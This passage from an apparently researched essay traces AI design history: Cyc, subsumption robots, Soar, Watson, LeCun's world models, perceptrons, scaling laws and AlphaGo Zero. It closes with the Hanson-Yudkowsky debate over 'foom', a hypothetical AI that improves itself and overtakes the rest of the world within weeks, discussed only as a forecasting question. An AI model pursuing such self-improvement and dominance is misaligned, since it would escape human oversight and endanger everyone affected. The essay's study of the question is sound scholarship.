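CycL can express what one government hopes another believes, but drawing conclusions in such an expressive language is very slow. Lenat and his staff looked for a fast general method, failed to find one, and began to write specialised programs for common kinds of problem. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

One of Cyc's specialised programs handles relations that form chains, such as location. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to go from city to state to country through dozens of steps. The specialised program works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Other programs solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones. When Cyc receives a problem, the most efficient program that can make progress works on it, and the others then receive the result. This repeats until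 Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat writes that the prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so his team switched it off in about 2013. Cyc worked just as well without it and sometimes ran slightly faster.

Cyc is some of the best evidence in the history of AI that specialised parts can do what a single mechanism cannot. It didn't learn its specialised methods for itself, though. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, its staff showed a human expert the steps it had taken, asked how he or she avoided them, and often wrote another program based on the answer.

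### What Lenat predicted and what Cyc achieved

Lenat repeatedly expected Cyc to start learning by itself within about ten years.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | Staff turned to the common sense that the articles left out |
| 1989 | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by about 1995 | Staff were still entering assertions by hand |
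| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning by 2005 | In a 2006 test of automatic entry, about half the sentences were correct |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything people collectively know by about 2011 | About 15 million assertions by 2015 |

In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts its final size at 30 million rules and its cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or roughly seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule. The cost per rule was reasonable and fell over time, but Cyc never reached the point at which it would learn on its own.

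Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could find people for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had already been in its knowledge base. If so, the knowledge base was useful beyond the subjects its staff had in mind, but the figure comes from the company, and the clinic's system also relied on conventional databases.

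Outsiders had no good way to check how well Cyc reasoned, though a project that spends 2,000 person-years on common sense should be able to show a test on which it does well. Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus." Wolfram had wanted to try Cyc on word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left after three of her seven fall down a drain. In 2015 the psychologist Gary Marcus, who later wrote the defence of Cyc with Lenat, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation.

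### The defence of Cyc

Lenat and Marcus argued that a trustworthy AI needs sixteen abilities, including explaining its conclusions and revising them when new information arrives. They thought language models struggled with most of these. These models learn to produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Cyc, by contrast, can trace each conclusion to the assertions behind it.

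Mistakes like that are a poor guide to later models. The argument about tracing is stronger, because a language model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, and a hospital or a court may need to know which premise was wrong.

They also admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad enough, and that it was worse at English than ChatGPT. They proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's statements, or generate millions of true but rarely stated sentences to train it on. A language model could translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, except that it described the date as touching the object. They hoped Cyc could repair such errors more easily than it could translate English from scratch.

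This is a sensible division of labour, but other researchers can hardly test it without access to Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research, possibly because it was a closed system. Wolfram thinks language models' success with common sense suggests that it doesn't require structured logic, though he allows that logic may be more efficient and perhaps more reliable.

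Cyc is an awkward case for both sides of the dispute over whether a mind must be built from many parts. It relied on the shortcut of hand-coding, with people entering almost everything in it. But it was also one of the largest aggregates anyone has built, with 1,100 reasoners and thousands of contexts, so critics of single principles can't dismiss it as another single-principle system like the General Problem Solver. Its failure to become generally intelligent is good evidence that a huge number of parts is not sufficient, but doesn't show whether many parts are necessary, because a defender can always say that Cyc needed different ones, such as senses or a better way to learn.

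### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks thought the missing parts were those that deal directly with the world. Robots at the time usually built a detailed internal model from their sensors, planned with it, and then acted. If the model was wrong or the planning slow, the robot was stuck. At MIT in the mid-1980s, Brooks proposed the *subsumption architecture*, in which every layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour by itself. Designers get one layer working, then add the next on top.

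His first robot of this kind was Allen, which measured distances with a ring of sonar sensors.

1. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things. Each sonar reading acted like a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move off.
2. The second layer made it wander. About every ten seconds, it picked a random direction and combined this with the push from obstacles.
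3. The third layer looked for distant places and headed for them. It replaced the random direction with its own, while the lowest layer continued to steer around obstacles.

A higher layer could replace a signal going into a lower one or block a signal coming out. When Allen swerved around a chair, the third layer measured how far the wheels had taken the robot and corrected the heading, without needing any information about the chair. If the third layer failed, the robot would still wander without bumping into things, an advantage over a chain of modules that all have to work.

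Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Vertebrates appeared around 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. Over 99% of the time since the first vertebrates therefore passed before humans appeared, while evolution was producing animals that could move around, sense their surroundings and survive. Brooks inferred that these abilities are the hard part, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple to add once an animal has them.

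How long an ability took to evolve is at best a rough measure of its difficulty. Evolution doesn't work towards reasoning, and our ancestors may have had little use for it until late. But Brooks's argument, if right, counts against the view that higher thought requires a great many parts of its own, since they would have had very little time to evolve.

Brooks had planned further layers for building maps, noticing changes, identifying objects and making plans. His student Maja Matarić built a robot, Toto, that mapped its surroundings from landmarks, but nobody extended the layers to general reasoning. One difficulty is that the lower layers respond to what the sensors detect now, whereas planning a trip to a shop requires a robot to keep track of things it can't currently sense and compare actions it hasn't taken. The philosopher David Kirsh argued in 1991 that many ordinary activities require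 concepts for the same reason. A robot can store information about things it can't currently sense, as Toto did, but the more it stores, the more it needs the internal model Brooks had hoped to avoid.

By the 1990s many robot builders had settled on a compromise, with fast reactions at the bottom and a conventional planner at the top. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, used his ideas in the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which sold in the tens of millions. A vacuum cleaner is close to ideal for his approach because it can be useful without planning far ahead.

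### Soar and other cognitive architectures

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking. People add the knowledge needed for each task, or the system learns it. Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began in the early 1980s, is one of the oldest still in use.

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in a *working memory*. All the rules that match it run at once and propose actions, while other rules supply preferences among them. If the preferences pick out one action, Soar takes it. Otherwise, Soar has reached an *impasse* and sets a subgoal of resolving it.

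For example, in the three-block problem that defeated simple means-ends analysis, C starts on top of A and the goal is to stack A on B on C. Soar could begin by moving C to the table, moving B onto C, or moving C onto B. If it has no rule for choosing among these moves, it tries them out in an internal copy of the situation and finds that moving C to the table leads to a solution. In a process its designers called *chunking*, Soar then stores a new rule for choosing this move in similar situations, so it won't have to search next time.

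In 1997 a Soar program flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise. It used more than 5,000 rules to follow orders, talk to other pilots and respond to enemies. This was a much broader task than balancing chemical equations, but people had studied how pilots work and then written the rules, as the builders of expert systems had done in other fields.

Soar needed more than the one kind of long-term memory and one kind of learning that Newell originally hoped would be enough. Some chunks took so long to match against working memory that learning slowed the program down. By 2008 Laird's group had added separate memories for facts and for past events, learning from rewards, and a component for mental images. Soar's history therefore offers some support for the view that a mind needs several kinds of memory. It is also a reason to be cautious about adding them, because after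 four decades people still have to supply much of the knowledge for each new task.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar design but a different purpose. It has separate modules for vision, memory and movement, and researchers judge it by how well its timing and mistakes match people's. They can learn something about human thought from a good match, even if the program can do little that other software can't.

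### Programs based on the Society of Mind

Very few people implemented Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents. Wolfram recalls that Minsky regarded Cyc as one of the few AI projects of the late 1980s that made sense, although it didn't use his theories much. In the early 1990s Doug Riecken, a former student of Minsky's, built M, an assistant for people working in a shared virtual office. It used several kinds of reasoning at once to guess what its users were doing with their documents.

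The most ambitious attempt was EM-ONE, which Push Singh completed at MIT in 2005. It controlled two simulated robots that had to cooperate to build a table. Singh gave it a library of stories about everyday situations and a set of *critics*, each of which recognised a kind of problem and used the stories to suggest what to do. Some critics dealt with problems in the world, such as a table leg out of reach, and others with mistakes in the program's reasoning, such as a wrong guess about the other robot's goal.

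EM-ONE showed that a program could combine physical, social and self-critical reasoning in one example. But Singh wrote its stories and critics by hand for a small simulated world, and he died the following year. The Society of Mind has therefore not been seriously tested at the scale Minsky described, partly because his book left programmers to decide what most of the agents should be.

### Watson

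IBM's Watson is probably the most successful system people have built from many parts. In February 2011 it beat the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. It combined more than 100 techniques for analysing clues, finding possible answers and judging the evidence.

IBM explained why so many components were needed using a clue about Portugal's celebration, in May 1898, of the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India. A program that only matches keywords might favour a sentence about Gary arriving in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal. A better source is a sentence about Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498, but it shares hardly any words with the clue. One component can subtract 400 from 1898, another can look up that Kappad Beach is in India, and a third can identify landing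 somewhere as a way of arriving, which together provide enough evidence to outweigh the keyword matches.

Each of Watson's components gave every possible answer a score. A learning program, rather than the engineers, set the weight of each component by comparing the scores with the correct answers to thousands of old questions. A useless component received little weight, so the engineers could easily add new ones, as long as each produced a numerical score.

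Watson could still make odd mistakes. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto", although with low confidence, when asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a war hero. IBM then tried to adapt its methods to medicine, which had no comparable archive of short questions with undisputed answers. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and never used it to treat patients. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022. Watson shows that assembling parts can work very well when designers know the task and can measure success, but this falls far short of assembling a general mind.

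### Joining the parts together

All these designers had to decide how parts would exchange information and which part would act.

| System | What the parts share | How it chooses between them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | assertions in CycL and faster equivalents | efficiency and time limits |
| Allen | signals on fixed connections | an order of priority set by the designer |
| Soar | one working memory | preference rules, or a subgoal if they disagree |
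| Watson | possible answers with scores | weights learned from old questions |

If every part needs its own connection to every other, the work grows with the square of the number of parts. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs, and with Cyc's 1,100 reasoners there are about 600,000. A common language avoids this, since each part then needs only one translation. But the language has to express any information one part might need to send another. CycL could express almost anything, which made it slow to reason with and made English hard to translate into it. Watson's numerical scores are very easy to combine, but they don't show why two components disagree.

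Numerical degrees of certainty also need a common meaning. Cyc's staff at first gave each assertion a number such as 0.99982. Lenat found this unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because any two numbers might have to be compared. His team replaced the numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another. Watson could use numbers because they could be calibrated against thousands of answered questions.

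Choosing which part should act can require almost as much understanding as the task itself. Allen's fixed priorities work because avoiding a collision is nearly always urgent. But a person may walk into a burning house to rescue a child, and no fixed ranking of behaviours can produce both this and ordinary caution. Fodor's question of how a module receives the right inputs also applies here. Soar's subgoals are a reasonable answer, but its programmers still have to supply knowledge about which considerations matter.

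Adding a part often forces changes to other parts. Cyc began with a simpler notation that gave each concept a list of slots to fill in, but it couldn't easily express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", let alone one country's beliefs about another's wishes. Around 1990 the team moved to a richer logic and had to re-enter much of the knowledge in the system. In a subsumption robot, a new layer overrides particular signals inside an older one, so its designer has to understand the older layer's wiring, and later changes to that wiring can break both layers. Watson mostly avoided this problem because its weights were retrained automatically.

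Enough work could in principle overcome these difficulties. But they suggest that the effort needed to build a mind grows faster than the number of its parts, and that learning how to combine parts may matter at least as much as having them.

### Current proposals

People still propose minds with designed parts, though the contents of those parts are usually learned. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon is perhaps closest to the older tradition. It is meant to let logical reasoning, neural networks and programs that evolve other programs work on one shared network of knowledge, so that one method can help when another gets stuck. Its developers have released the software but have not yet shown that the combination produces general intelligence.

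The best-funded proposal comes from Yann LeCun, who believes language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a system with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a short-term memory stores it, and a world model predicts how it will change. A cost module measures how undesirable each predicted state is, partly through drives that the designer builds in. An actor proposes actions, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

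To plan, the system starts from the current state *s*₀ and a proposed series of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. The world model *f* predicts each following state, and the actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost *C*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), choosing the actions to minimise *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ)

If the modules are neural networks, the actor can use gradients to improve every action in a sequence at once. This is much more efficient than trying sequences one by one, although it can settle on a plan that is only better than similar ones. LeCun also wants the world model to predict an abstract summary of what will happen and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

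In 2025 his colleagues at Meta tested part of this design with V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories it had not seen. When people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

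LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised about a billion dollars to develop world models. The same month, he and academic colleagues published LeWorldModel, a much smaller network that learns to predict directly from images and can train on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned well on several simulated control tasks.

This progress has mostly been in perception and prediction, the modules that a general learning method can train from recordings. LeCun's proposal avoids much of the labour that went into Cyc, since nobody has to write down that unsupported objects fall. But his 2022 paper left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into subgoals, and people still did that job in the robot experiments, so the proposal still lacks a way to decide what each part should do.

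## How did general learning methods get further than hand-built designs?

The networks in LeCun's proposal learn by a method that few AI researchers took seriously in the 1970s. The method descends from the *perceptron*, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron makes a yes-or-no decision about an image using detectors that each cover part of the image and output 1 or 0. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

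*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) illustrates the idea with pebbles on a seesaw that has seven equally spaced positions. A detector at position *i* outputs 1 if a pebble is there, and its weight is *i* − 4, so pebbles on the left count as negative and pebbles on the right as positive. If the weighted outputs add up to more than 0, the seesaw tips to the right.

Rosenblatt's machine could find its own weights. After each mistake, it moved the weights of the active detectors up or down, depending on which answer would have been correct. This procedure always finds suitable weights eventually if any exist, and Minsky and Papert asked when they do.

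### What a perceptron cannot compute

Their best-known example is *parity*, the question of whether an image has an odd number of black squares. Suppose there are only two squares, with one detector for each. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The perceptron has to meet four conditions:

- Both squares are white, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first is black, so the answer is yes: *w*₁ > *θ*
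- Only the second is black, so the answer is yes: *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both are black, so the answer is no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

The second and third conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is more than 2*θ*. Since *θ* isn't negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also more than *θ*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work.

A detector that looked at both squares together would solve the problem, but Minsky and Papert proved that at least one detector has to look at every square, however many there are. Parity depends only on the number of black squares, *t*, so we can average the perceptron's total over every rearrangement of the squares. This gives a polynomial in *t* whose degree is at most the number of squares that any one detector looks at. With *n* squares, this average has to cross the threshold *n* times as *t* rises from 0 to *n*, and a polynomial of degree *k*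 can cross a line at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. On a 20 × 20 grid, some detector would have to look at all 400 squares, so the perceptron could not compute parity just by adding up evidence from small parts of the image.

Minsky and Papert also proved that perceptrons with small detectors can't tell whether a figure is in one piece, which is a more useful task than telling odd from even. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end would join them, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. For the perceptron to answer correctly, each change alone has to push the total above the threshold. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so making both changes pushes the total even higher, and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is connected. This is the two-square problem with the ends of the figure in place of the squares.

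The theorems are correct, but readers drew much broader conclusions from them. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* lists some of these, such as that neural networks are useless for vision, and estimates that the confusion delayed the field by more than a decade. The book probably doesn't deserve all the blame, since the computers of the 1970s were too slow to train a useful network anyway. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that some hostility was behind the research, but pointed out that over half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. He and Minsky had wanted people to ask which tasks networks were suited to, rather than judge them good or bad overall.

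### Training the layers in between

A network with a middle layer can compute parity quite easily. For an image of 400 squares, it needs 400 middle units, each an ordinary perceptron connected to every square. The first switches on if at least one square is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which leaves 1 if the number of black squares is odd and 0 if it is even.

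Minsky and Papert's book defines such machines, but nobody had a good way to train the middle units. When the output is wrong, it isn't obvious which of the 400 units caused the mistake. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that adding layers would prove "sterile", though they thought somebody should check.

*Backpropagation* solves this problem. It first replaces the sudden threshold with a smooth curve, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on a unit that is either fully on or fully off. The program then works out each weight's effect on the loss *L* by multiplying the effects along the way. If a weight *w* affects a middle unit *h*, which affects the output *y*, then

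∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*h* × ∂*h*/∂*w*

The program starts at the output and works backwards, so it can reuse its results for the later layers when it reaches the earlier ones. One backward pass finds the effect of every weight and takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Testing a million weights by changing them one at a time would take a million runs. Several people worked out versions of this method, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, but it became widely known only when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

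Minsky and Papert remained unconvinced. Papert stressed that a network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn two-square parity. He thought people were drawn to such networks mainly by the prospect of bigger machines that "will learn whatever is learnable with no innate disposition", which he regarded as a return to behaviourism. In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of their book, he and Minsky argued that success on toy problems was weak evidence about large ones. They thought the brain's powers came from many small, specialised networks that evolution had connected in particular ways, rather than from one uniform network.

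They had reason to worry, because gradient descent can get stuck at weights that are better than all nearby ones but still bad, and in 1988 nobody could show that large networks would avoid this. In practice they mostly do, perhaps because when a network has billions of weights, some small change to them will nearly always improve it.

Parity remains hard to learn from examples when there are many squares. A network that counts 399 squares correctly and misses one does no better than guessing, so the gradient gives almost no indication of progress, like Simon's safe without the clicks that mark a correct dial setting. In most tasks people want machines to do, a partial solution is still useful. A translation can be partly right, and a program that recognises ears will be better at recognising cats even if it can't recognise tails. General learning succeeded partly because so many tasks are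 of this kind.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as though the computation available to them will stay the same, in which case the best way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. Over a longer period, methods that can use more computation overtake programs improved in this way. For example, if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys ten times as much in just under seven years, which matches the gain from knowledge that makes a program ten times as efficient.

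Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build knowledge into their systems, get a satisfying improvement, reach a plateau, and then lose to somebody who has scaled up search or learning, the two kinds of method he thinks can use unlimited computation. His four main cases are broadly right, but in each of them people still supplied more than his essay suggests.

| Field | What researchers had built in | What did better | What people still supplied |
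|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human ways of judging a position | Deep search, in 1997 | A scoring formula and a library of openings |
| Go | Knowledge meant to reduce searching | Search, with learning from self-play | The rules and the design of the network |
| Speech | Words, speech sounds and the shape of the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep networks | Pronouncing dictionaries, for decades |
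| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other geometric features | Deep networks | The structure of the network and over a million labelled photographs |

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He accepts much of what the aggregation argument claims about minds but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks people should stop trying to write the contents down by hand, because nobody could ever finish, and should build only methods that can find them.

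### Brooks and other critics

Rodney Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful vision networks owed a lot to human design. A *convolutional network* applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks thought a network would need an absurd amount of resources to learn to do this without that design. He also objected that networks needed vastly more examples than people do, that somebody had to design an architecture for each kind of task, and that the price of computation was no longer falling as it used to. He thought we should judge a solution by everything it requires, including human ingenuity.

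Convolution is a good test of this disagreement because researchers later tried doing without most of it. In 2020 a team at Google trained a *transformer*, the type of network that language models use, to classify images cut into square patches. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Brooks was right that the built-in structure saves a great deal of data, but the advantage disappears with enough data, as Sutton argued.

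Protein structure prediction followed a similar pattern. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which far outperformed its rivals in 2020, had specially designed components for comparing related proteins and for handling rotations in space. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 simplified the first and dropped the second, and it could predict the structures of more kinds of molecule. The specialised design was still worthwhile, because biologists were able to use it for almost three years before its successor appeared.

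Other critics think Sutton chose his cases selectively. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the counterexample of Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a tree of legal moves. This is a problem for the view that neural networks are enough on their own, but less of a problem for Sutton, who counts search as one of his two general methods. A better example from the same article is work by Jiayuan Mao at MIT on questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A pure neural network needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. When a network identified the objects and a symbolic program reasoned about them, a tenth as many examples were enough, and 1% as many gave 92% accuracy.

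Sutton told *Nature*, where Scientific American's article first appeared, that the lesson still applies and that adding hand-made symbolic parts is probably a mistake. But his essay is mainly about which methods win eventually, and a hospital or a robot builder may need something that works with the data they have now. Games, speech and photographs are also fields where a simulator or the internet can supply nearly unlimited examples. A robot handling plates can't learn this way outside a simulation, because each mistake would break a plate.

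People still choose the architecture, the data and the objective, and these choices matter a lot. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that better methods alone had halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months since 2012. But they attributed most of the overall improvement to greater computation. The better methods make general learning more efficient, which is the sort of human ingenuity that Sutton recommends. Very few of them involve building facts about grammar or physics into a network.

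### What a larger model buys

By 2020 researchers could predict fairly well how much a language model would improve if they made it bigger. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, fell smoothly as they increased its size, training data and computation. The model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference within a broad range. These findings count against the idea that each improvement requires a new part.

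In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results, usually known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other constants determine how much the model's finite size (*A* and α) and limited training text (*B* and β) add to the loss. The team's values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

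Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the middle term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, so it falls from 0.083 to 0.066. This lowers the total by about 0.017, or less than 1%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.7%. A second doubling would lower the total by about a fifth less than the first.

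Doubling the size of an enormous network lowers its average loss only slightly, but small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. The average includes many tokens that are either obvious or impossible to guess, so the improvement may be concentrated where predicting the next token requires getting a sum right or remembering who is speaking. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

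The constants were measured on one kind of network and one collection of text, and they turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. One of the original researchers explained that the program fitting the curve had stopped too early. The corrected values were roughly *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

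| For a model of Chinchilla's size | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would always remain | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Saving from doubling the weights | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Saving from doubling the text | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Saving from doubling both | 0.046 | 0.034 |

In the corrected formula, the benefit of a larger model is almost the same, but extra text is worth much less than the original formula implied. DeepMind's advice to increase weights and text in about equal proportion, with around 20 tokens per weight, fits the corrected formula better than the original. Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only a little over a fifth as much text. Gopher took about the same computation to train and did worse on nearly every test. Developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per weight for models they expect many people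 to use, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### AlphaGo with its parts removed

Go shows more directly what happens when designers take hand-made parts out. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, had quite a few of them:

1. A *policy network* suggested likely moves. It first learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself.
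2. A separate *value network* estimated who would win from a given position.
3. A faster, cruder program used small patterns of stones to play each game out to the end as a second opinion.
4. A tree search combined all this to choose a move.

The designers also gave the networks hand-made descriptions of the board, such as how many empty points surrounded each group of stones.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games, quick playouts or hand-made descriptions of the board. It received only the positions of the stones over the last few moves and whose turn it was. One network did the work of the earlier two. AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search and self-play, which together formed a training loop. At each turn, the network suggested moves and the search explored about 1,600 continuations, which usually produced a better choice than the network's first suggestion.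 After the game, gradient descent adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its forecast closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search better.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It would take about 27 people, each playing ten games a day for fifty years, to play that many games. DeepMind then trained a larger network for forty days. DeepMind's published ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead makes a player a ten-to-one favorite.

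| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, early 2017 | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after forty days | no | 5,185 |
| The same network without any search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had almost the same network and training procedure as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made descriptions and the playouts. Master was rated 1,119 points above the Lee Sedol version, and Zero was rated 1,446 points above it. So most of the improvement came from a better general method, and the rest came from removing human knowledge. The better method included a type of layer that researchers had invented for recognising photographs. DeepMind found that this layer added about 600 points, and that merging the two networks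 added about another 600.

The last row of the table shows that without the search, the network was slightly weaker than the program of 2015. Zero was much simpler than its predecessors, but it still combined two methods, neither of which would have done nearly as well alone. The designers had also built in the rules, the grid and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its mirror image.

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a more general version of its Go program AlphaGo Zero, had also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, and had beaten leading programs at both. But removing built-in knowledge of the game increased the computation needed for learning. In 2019 the programmer David Wu reported that his program KataGo had learned Go with roughly a fiftieth of the computation that comparable programs needed. Most of his improvements could apply to other games, but some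 were specific to Go.

A program can apparently learn to beat every professional Go player without learning everything that amateurs know. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against the program KataGo at superhuman settings. It won largely by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged the safety of large groups of stones arranged in a ring, a mistake that decent amateurs don't make.

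### A few insights or thousands?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2008 about whether progress like AlphaGo Zero's could happen across all mental tasks at once. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. How likely this is depends partly on whether intelligence needs a few big ideas, which a single team could find, or a great many small ones, which a single team probably couldn't.

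Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten deep insights, or even one or two, separated the programs of the time from something superhuman. His main evidence was that people dominate chimpanzees, although the two species' brains differ fairly little and had little time to diverge. This suggested to him that a small change in a mind's design, or *architecture*, can make an enormous difference. He also pointed out that people make many systematic errors in reasoning, so a better design should be possible.

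In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) gave a different explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Once our ancestors had language, they could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. A small change may have been enough to push culture past a threshold, after which most of the difference came from accumulated knowledge. Hanson thought AI's abilities would also come mainly from a vast amount of knowledge and computing power, with new architectures making only minor contributions. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he cited Watson as a recent success of that kind.

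Hanson also cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else, yet his team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools like these also need "thousands of small insights" from the people who build and use them.

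In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a trading firm. Beforehand, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson himself gave the result little weight, because he believed that people arguing for unusual views tend to gain votes in such debates.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger. It came from one laboratory and had a simple design, whereas Hanson had expected AI to depend on components from many companies. In two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far stronger than them, without any self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky had described. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

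Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, so one impressive tool is weak evidence of how complicated a general intelligence has to be. He thought the best evidence was the brain, which is very complicated.

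Hanson was right that success at Go doesn't show that a simple method can do everything, because Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator. But his argument is hard to test, since he could describe almost any single program as one more tool. A simple method that learned many unrelated tasks at once would have been much harder to dismiss, and large language models are close to that.

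### Who predicted better?

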